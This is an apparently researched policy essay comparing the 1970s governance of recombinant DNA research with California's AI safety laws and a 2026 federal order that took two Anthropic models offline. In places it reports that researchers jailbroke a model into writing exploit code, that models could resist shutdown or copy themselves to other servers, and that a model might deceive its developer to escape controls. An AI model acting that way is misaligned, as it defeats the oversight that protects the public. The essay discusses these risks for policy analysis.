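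Agencies have a bias too, since their officials have a reason to be too cautious about each product. When the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug that kills people, the victims are known and the officials face a hearing, but hardly anyone knows whom a delayed drug would have saved. Meanwhile, the politicians above these officials spend too little on preventing disasters. A government could therefore hold back a useful medical AI model for years while doing almost nothing about a more dangerous one that its laws don't cover.

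## Genetic engineering in the 1970s: scientists' rules and a city council's vote

In the 1970s, scientists and then local politicians had to decide whether to restrict recombinant DNA technology, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. The outcome of their decisions is now known. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes the scientists' 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, as a touchstone for later technologies, including AI.

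### The scientists' halt

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, wanted her to stop. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he feared the altered bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

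Three years later, Berg chaired a committee of 11 scientists that published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. One would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but they all observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

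In the economists' model of advice, a warning is most believable when it comes from someone who would rather go ahead. The letter fits this well, because its signatories worked in the field and were asking themselves, as well as their rivals, to stop. They may also have been protecting the field. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later recollection that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They may have preferred a short halt on their own terms to a longer one imposed by others.

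Some of the letter's signatories also had a commercial interest. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had helped invent the basic techniques. Stanford applied for a patent on these in November 1974, four months after the letter, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise them led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. The letter asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" experiments that put ordinary animal genes into bacteria, and it was these experiments that suggested bacteria could be used to make drugs. That doesn't show that the signatories treated these experiments more leniently to protect profits, since the ones they did halt looked more dangerous.

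### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. Most were American scientists, and the rest included 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the participants had agreed most of the work could resume, provided that the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk.

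| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless species that don't normally exchange genes | Access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps microbes in; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
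| High | Making a highly virulent microbe resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of waste and exhaust air |

The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous even for the strictest laboratory. These included copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

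Berg and colleagues expected estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first", and recommended strict initial standards that scientists could change as they learned more. They had the most confidence in using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, because these would offer some protection even if a worker made a mistake.

The statement also acknowledged that containment could reduce the chance of an escape but not eliminate it. So when the scientists decided which precautions were enough, they were deciding how much risk was acceptable for everyone who lived near a laboratory, and their expertise gave them no special claim to make that decision. The Boston-area chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no representative at Asilomar, but it told the participants in an open letter that the public needed to take part in such decisions.

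The conference also left out the ethics of genetic engineering and its possible use to make weapons. A narrow agenda had some merit, because a few days is long enough to agree on laboratory precautions but not on whether people should alter human genes. But the organisers were deciding which risks to consider as well as how to reduce them. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, thinks the whole debate concentrated on accidents and "completely ignored" deliberate misuse, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

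On June 23, 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, released guidelines based on the Asilomar scale. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, the most secure. Most of the committee members who drafted them were biomedical researchers. Park and Thacher (1977) complained in *Dealing With Experts*, an article for Science for the People's magazine, that most of the members already used the techniques or planned to. The guidelines bound researchers with federal grants but not private companies.

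### The mayor and Harvard's laboratory

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether they were good enough. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in one of its existing buildings. It had advertised a public meeting on the plan in a local newspaper, but the notice described the work as "renovating" space and didn't mention recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone came. Then in June the *Boston Phoenix* put the laboratory on its cover, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called the hearing.

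Vellucci knew little about molecular biology and had been picking fights with Harvard for years. He had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. But *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that he asked a question the scientists' system didn't cover: if the research was risky enough to need a P3 laboratory, would it be safer in a P4 laboratory somewhere nobody lived? He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean replied that he would be sympathetic to the mayor's position.

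This question was about who bears the harm, and Vellucci could ask it without understanding the experiments. His motives were mixed, since attacking Harvard was popular with his voters. But he also represented an industrial district whose residents had long complained that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put workplaces, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease he caught at work.

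Massachusetts law allowed cities to prevent activities that might injure public health. At a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the halt. It also created a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards.

### How the review board worked

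The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. In his memo to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a panel of supporters and opponents of the research because they would have spent their time trying to win over any neutral members. He rejected a panel of scientists too, because the dispute had started among scientists and knowledgeable ones who hadn't already taken a side would be hard to find. He also thought it was a problem to let scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

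Sullivan instead appointed nine residents, none of whom did recombinant DNA research. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, an infectious disease doctor, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic who studied social and environmental policy. Many present-day citizens' assemblies, by contrast, pick ordinary people at random. The chairman, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

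The board had to decide only whether P3 research could harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports. Over more than four months, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, and deliberated for another 25 hours. Scheffler describes it as a "citizens' court" in which the research had to be proven safe beyond reasonable doubt.

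Krimsky wrote afterwards, in comments printed with Park and Thacher's article, that many of the scientists' assurances relied on analogy or extrapolation from a few results, not on hard data. Some members also doubted that the results of a safety test done under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. People can spot such weaknesses without being able to do the experiments themselves.

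In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made these compulsory. Institutions had to:

- write a safety manual for the city to review, and train all laboratory staff;
- include a technician and an outside community representative on their own safety committees;
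- use specially weakened microbes in every P3 experiment;
- test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics;
- try to find out whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, and report unusual illnesses to the city.

A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. If the NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the committee would still have to approve the change. An institution that broke the rules could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance also banned experiments that needed more containment than a P3 laboratory with weakened bacteria. Unlike the NIH guidelines, it applied to everyone in the city, including companies.

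Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a total ban, which failed. The council then passed the ordinance 9–0, with the mayor voting in favor, seven months after splitting 5–4 on the same question.

George Wald and Matthew Meselson, eminent Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. This is probably the best evidence that the board's judgement was sound, because Wald opposed the research it had just allowed. The newspaper also reported that the board had taken its extra safeguards from other groups' studies, so it only had to judge which ones were worth adopting.

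Cambridge had advantages that other places would lack. Park and Thacher thought the board had resisted pressure from Harvard partly because local scientists were willing to testify against the research. In a town with one laboratory and no dissenters, the same nine board members might have heard only one side. The outcome also depended on Sullivan, who could have chosen members much friendlier to the universities.

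The board left ethics off its agenda too, saying the "philosophical issues" went beyond its task. But it insisted that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept the risk.

### Success or overcaution

The feared epidemics never came. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, quotes Berg's 2008 statement that none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had been a hazard to public health. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

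This record may mean that the precautions prevented a disaster, or that the experiments were never dangerous. Harm did not become more common as the NIH relaxed the precautions and many more laboratories took up the techniques, which suggests that the original rules were stricter than most experiments needed. Direct tests also suggested this. In 1979, NIH scientists reported that mice did not become infected when they ate bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus.

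But nobody had these results in 1974, and nobody could have recalled bacteria that had spread through the population, so it was reasonable to start with strict rules. The scientists' halt and the council's halt also disrupted research fairly little, since each lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments.

Local regulation didn't drive the industry away either. About 90 communities around Boston had passed their own rules by 2024, and the area has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that the rules helped, because investors preferred a town with settled requirements to one where a frightened public might suddenly demand a ban. In June 1982, for example, a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. The company was then negotiating with the city over a much larger plant, and its president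 took samples from the sewers and answered officials' questions. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, so it's hard to say how much the rules contributed.

Critics of Asilomar say its main harm was to public trust. According to an essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually made people suspicious of them. Events in Cambridge give this some support, since residents learned of the laboratory from a newspaper after Harvard had begun the approval process.

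### How far the comparison with AI goes

A report by the research organisation RAND, which compares AI with genetic engineering and three other technologies, warns that people already use such analogies to justify particular ways of governing AI. The 1970s provide good evidence for the modest claim that safety rules need not stop a technology from advancing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* both make this claim. But genetic engineering turning out to be safe is not evidence that AI will be safe.

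Bacteria were easier to contain than AI models are. A company could grow them in a sealed tank and sell only the insulin they made. Most AI companies make money by letting customers use the model itself, so they can confine it for a few months of testing but not permanently. Weakened bacteria also can't plan an escape, whereas a model that is good at finding security flaws in software might find one in the system meant to confine it.

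The Asilomar scientists could also assign an experiment a risk level before anyone ran it, because they knew where the DNA came from. AI companies' safety frameworks borrow the idea of a risk scale, and Anthropic modelled its first set of safety levels on those for biological laboratories. But a company often finds out what a model can do only after training it, when the most expensive part of the work is done and the pressure to release the model is greatest.

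The NIH could also threaten to withdraw grants, but that threat would barely affect frontier AI companies, which run on private capital. Even in the 1970s, it didn't always work. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the commercially driven race to clone the insulin gene. According to Scheffler, companies soon accounted for at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA. AI today has much more in common with that industry than with the academic field of 1974, so Cambridge's ordinance, which bound companies, is a better precedent than Asilomar.

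Still, the best-known attempts to apply this history to AI have imitated Asilomar. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference at the same site and published a set of AI principles, and in 2023 it called for a temporary pause in training the most powerful systems. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the principles, and the process that produced them, copied problematic aspects of the original conference, which also left technical experts in charge. The main strength of the 1974 call for a halt was that it came from some of the people who would have done the experiments, and they stopped. The 2023 letter lacked this strength, and the leading AI companies carried on.

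A city could not regulate AI the way Cambridge regulated genetic engineering. The laboratory, the sewers and most of the people at immediate risk were in Cambridge, but a model trained in one city can harm people anywhere. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, made a similar objection in 1976, when he said that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". This is a strong reason to give decisions about AI safety to a national government or an international body.

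The board spent about five months judging a whole class of experiments, and left individual proposals to the city's new committee. A legislature could divide the work on AI in the same way, as Congress already does with drugs and aircraft, so that each decision wouldn't have to take that long.

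## California's AI safety laws, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, California's legislators considered a bill to regulate frontier AI models. Some of the world's best-known AI researchers publicly disagreed about it, which put the legislators in a similar position to the Cambridge review board, which had heard from scientists on both sides before it decided. The outcome mattered well outside the state because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

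### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

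Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

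The bill would also have banned the release of any covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but it didn't say how much risk was unreasonable. The company would have judged the risk first, the attorney general could have sued if he disagreed, and a court would have made the final decision. Among other factors, the court could have considered how the company's safety protocol compared with its competitors', which would have been a weak test if every company was taking too much risk.

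If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The court could also award damages.

Amendments had already weakened the bill considerably. In August 2024, legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and perjury charges for false safety statements. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred.

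An earlier change mattered more for the veto. The first draft also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have caught cheaper models as training methods improved, but developers would have struggled to know in advance whether the law applied to them. Legislators replaced this provision with the $100 million test, which is much easier to apply but exempts any model that costs less, however dangerous it is.

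### The split among researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun opposed it. Other opponents included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images helped start the modern AI boom, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team.

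Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a letter calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. They expected the next generation of AI to pose severe risks without more care and oversight. They also pointed out that the bill demanded little, since companies would need no licence and would assess the risks of their own models.

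Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models. She argued that companies would then stop publishing model weights, and that university researchers who depend on published models would suffer most. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also feared the bill would harm open models, and thought worries about existential risk were premature at best. Ng argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

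Ng's comparison works better for models with published weights than for models with private ones. A motor manufacturer can do almost nothing to stop a customer from building a bomb. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can cut off a user who keeps making them, but it loses most of that control once it publishes the weights.

The final text partly addressed Li's objection by applying the shutdown duty only to models under the developer's control. A company could therefore have published weights without being able to switch off every copy. But it would still have had to take reasonable care that copies did not pose an unreasonable risk. Nobody knew how a court would apply that standard to a model with a million downloads, so a cautious company might well have decided not to publish.

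Only part of this dispute was about AI. Hinton and LeCun disagreed about how dangerous future models would be, and researchers have some claim to be heard on that forecast. Li and Ng were mostly predicting how companies and investors would respond to legal liability. Economists and lawyers study that question, and inventing a way to train neural networks doesn't make anyone good at answering it. Even if all five had agreed, legislators would still have needed other advice and had to decide how much lost research to accept in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe.

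Several opponents also had interests the bill could harm. Meta published the weights of its best models, and Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Their arguments could still be right, but a legislator had reason to discount them somewhat. Hinton, by contrast, had left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about AI's dangers.

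The companies mostly opposed the bill. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described "staunch resistance" from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, which wanted the federal government to make the rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his company xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also asked the governor to sign it. Many of them did so against their employer's position, which makes their support more credible.

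The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Although 78 legislators had heard the arguments and voted yes, the decision belonged to one other politician, Governor Gavin Newsom.

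### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objections were to how it chose which models to regulate. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the views that the danger was imaginary and that only Washington should deal with it, and he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention the bill's effect on published weights, which had been central to the researchers' case against it.

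Newsom's best technical argument was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several benchmarks. DeepSeek estimated that the computing power for the underlying model's final training run cost less than $6 million.

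The bill would have let a state agency change the number of operations each year from 2027, but it fixed the $100 million minimum, apart from adjustments for inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost $6 million. The minimum would also have exempted larger models as computing became cheaper. If the price halved, a developer could do twice as many operations for the same $100 million.

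Still, this is a poor reason to regulate neither kind of model. The most expensive models have usually reached new levels of ability first, and cheaper ones have caught up later. Rules for the largest models would therefore have given the state early warning of what smaller ones would soon be able to do, even if they could not have contained the danger. Newsom could have asked for the original performance test back, or for a separate rule on specialised biological models.

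His second objection was that the bill didn't account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This objection makes sense for harms like a biased hiring decision, which depend on where an employer uses the software, but much less sense for critical harms. The same general-purpose model can help one person with homework and another with a pathogen, and someone planning an attack will not disclose that their use is high-risk. The bill also regulated how the developer handled the model as a whole, and didn't require a separate safety assessment for each use.

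Newsom's complaint about evidence is harder to judge. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. There was little public evidence in 2024 that any model could cause a critical harm, and a legislature that acts on guesses may choose the wrong safeguards. But companies held much of the relevant evidence, and the veto delayed one way of getting it, since the bill would have made them keep test results, report incidents and admit auditors.

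TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported Wiener's complaint that Newsom, in his veto message, criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can cover the wrong models and also burden the ones it covers. But someone who mainly feared dangerous small models would normally want a broader law. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto for a different reason, with its president saying that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). Newsom mentioned innovation too, but it is unclear from his message how much weight he gave it.

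### The 2025 expert report and SB 53

On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that experts would help California develop "workable guardrails". Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed the bill, while neither Hinton nor Bengio, its most famous scientific supporters, was among the group's leaders.

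The group published a draft, took public comments and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The report drew on empirical research, simulations and the history of other industries, and did not endorse or oppose any particular bill. It mainly recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check these disclosures, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It also advised against relying on computing power alone to decide which models to regulate.

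Wiener used the report to support a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites the report in its opening findings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the main provisions legislators had dropped since 2024.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
| --- | --- | --- |
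| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Limit on release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None, but the company must follow its own published safety framework |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
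| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who manage serious safety risks |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to definitions | State agency, with an expert board's approval | Legislature, on a state department's advice |

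The biggest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under SB 1047, a court could have ruled that a company had taken too much. Under SB 53, a large company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework or lying about it. A company that promises little can comply easily. The fine is also a weak deterrent because it is capped at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large company's revenue. But the state can impose it before any harm occurs, for example when a company fails to publish a required document.

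SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised a year earlier, so it is no more likely to cover a small, specialised model than the bill he vetoed. The legislators acknowledged this gap in their findings, writing that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. Newsom may have thought that an imperfect threshold mattered less when the duties were lighter. If so, he cared at least as much about how heavy the duties were as about the technical flaw.

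The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, if a model escapes but injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the company has to report it only if the model deceived its developer to get around the controls and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would fit SB 1047's definition more easily.

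The law also overrides any rule on catastrophic risk from frontier models that a Californian city or county adopts after the start of 2025, so no city council there could do what Cambridge did in 1977.

### Auditors and a shutdown power

The 2025 report recommended independent checks, but SB 53 requires a large company only to describe how it uses outside assessors. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 lets the state give official credentials to "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from checking compliance with the state's AI laws. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would compromise their judgement.

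Neither law requires anyone to commission an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm. This gives companies that expect a good result a reason to buy one, but those that expect a bad result can skip it. SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, perhaps partly because it required so little of developers.

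Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to put parts of the two laws into effect about a year early and to consult a new group of experts about stronger laws. The experts' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the proposals, which would let the state set minimum safety standards for every AI company and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Licensed auditors would test the largest developers' models throughout training and deployment, and send the state their unredacted findings. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic did not have unredacted access to the evidence behind it.

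Auditors may go easy on companies they hope to work with again. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that they were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report therefore suggests the state consider assigning auditors to companies. That would remove much of the pressure, though an auditor might still want a job at the company later.

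The report also proposes letting officials order emergency shutdowns of AI models. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the company could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed.

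A company would also have to prove beforehand that its shutdown procedure worked. Independent testers would check the procedure periodically, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. This improves on a written promise, because an untested procedure may fail when it is needed. It does little about models already running on outside servers, which Al Bayan acknowledges are hard to stop.

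An unnecessary shutdown could disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, but the state could reverse it within days, so it seems reasonable to let officials act before a court rules. However, a state emergency office knows far more about wildfires than about frontier models, so officials would depend heavily on the auditors to recognise an emergency.

None of this is law yet. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on incident reporting and a shutdown power. It also reports that members of Congress proposed federal bills with some of the same features that month.

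### Who chose the experts

A politician who wanted to follow expert advice in 2024 would still not have known whether to sign SB 1047, because Hinton and LeCun disagreed about it and had equally good scientific credentials. Politicians disagreed too, with the governor and most of the Legislature on opposite sides despite belonging to the same party.

But Newsom could decide whom to consult next. In 2024 he chose a prominent critic of the bill to help lead his group. In 2026 he chose Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, who study how societies govern technology, Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. Their group supported outside audits, a proven shutdown procedure, protection for contractors who report dangers, and a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The first three closely resemble parts of SB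 1047 that legislators had abandoned, and the deadline is stricter than the one in SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed it.

Models became much more capable between the two reports, and AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026. The same experts might therefore have given stricter advice the second time, so we can't conclude that Newsom simply picked people who would tell him what he wanted to hear. His political position had also changed. CalMatters describes him as widely expected to run for president, and he presented the new proposals as a contrast to Donald Trump's approach. We can't tell from the record how much each of these factors mattered. A governor who chooses the experts can also choose when to consult them and can ignore part of their advice, as California did when it left mandatory audits out of SB 53.

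There is a good case that the slower process improved the law. Li's group included a leading opponent of SB 1047 and still recommended outside checks, which made the idea harder to dismiss as one pushed by people who feared extinction. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, but the state had until January 2027 to write the regulations for them, so the first auditors might have had no official standard to apply. California has since built its rules in a sensible order: it started with disclosure, then decided who may call themselves an auditor, and may now make audits compulsory.

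But the process doesn't seem to have persuaded many legislators. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. Newsom was the one who had to be persuaded, and legislators persuaded him partly by removing duties that his own later experts wanted to restore. The delay was modest for disclosure but much longer for audits, which California still doesn't require.

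SB 1047 included a better way to choose experts than leaving it to the governor after a dispute has begun. Its Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, with seats reserved for specialists in AI safety, weapons, cybersecurity and open-source software, as well as for academics and someone from the AI industry. The governor would have appointed five members and legislative leaders four, and nobody with a financial stake in a regulated company could have served. These rules would have made it harder for a politician to fill the board with people on one side. But whoever appointed a member could have dismissed them at any time, so a governor who disliked the board's advice could still have replaced most of it.

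## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the federal government used a law written for other purposes to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from all users. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 safe enough for the public, and the government overruled that judgment three days after the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Five months after the order, California's experts proposed an emergency power to shut down AI models.

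### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Because the underlying system was so capable, the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on people not getting past these safeguards.

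Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

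The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

On June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. US export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

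On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce.

### Who decided, and why

Bessent and other officials made the decision and President Trump then signed off on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. So an elected politician approved the order on the advice of appointed officials, who had consulted a technical agency. The warning went from Amazon's researchers to their chief executive, then to the Treasury secretary, and then to the president. MacKenzie's work on missile testing suggests that caveats can get lost when a warning is passed along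 in this way, but there is no public record of what Trump heard.

The government never published its reasons. Lutnick gave none in his letter, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Most of what the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic and an outside expert it consulted. The government's account comes mainly from unnamed officials and from posts on X by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump.

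The administration's and Anthropic's accounts conflict. Sacks wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). White House officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate, Fortune (2026) reported, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, while an administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguards were likely to stop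 every jailbreak.

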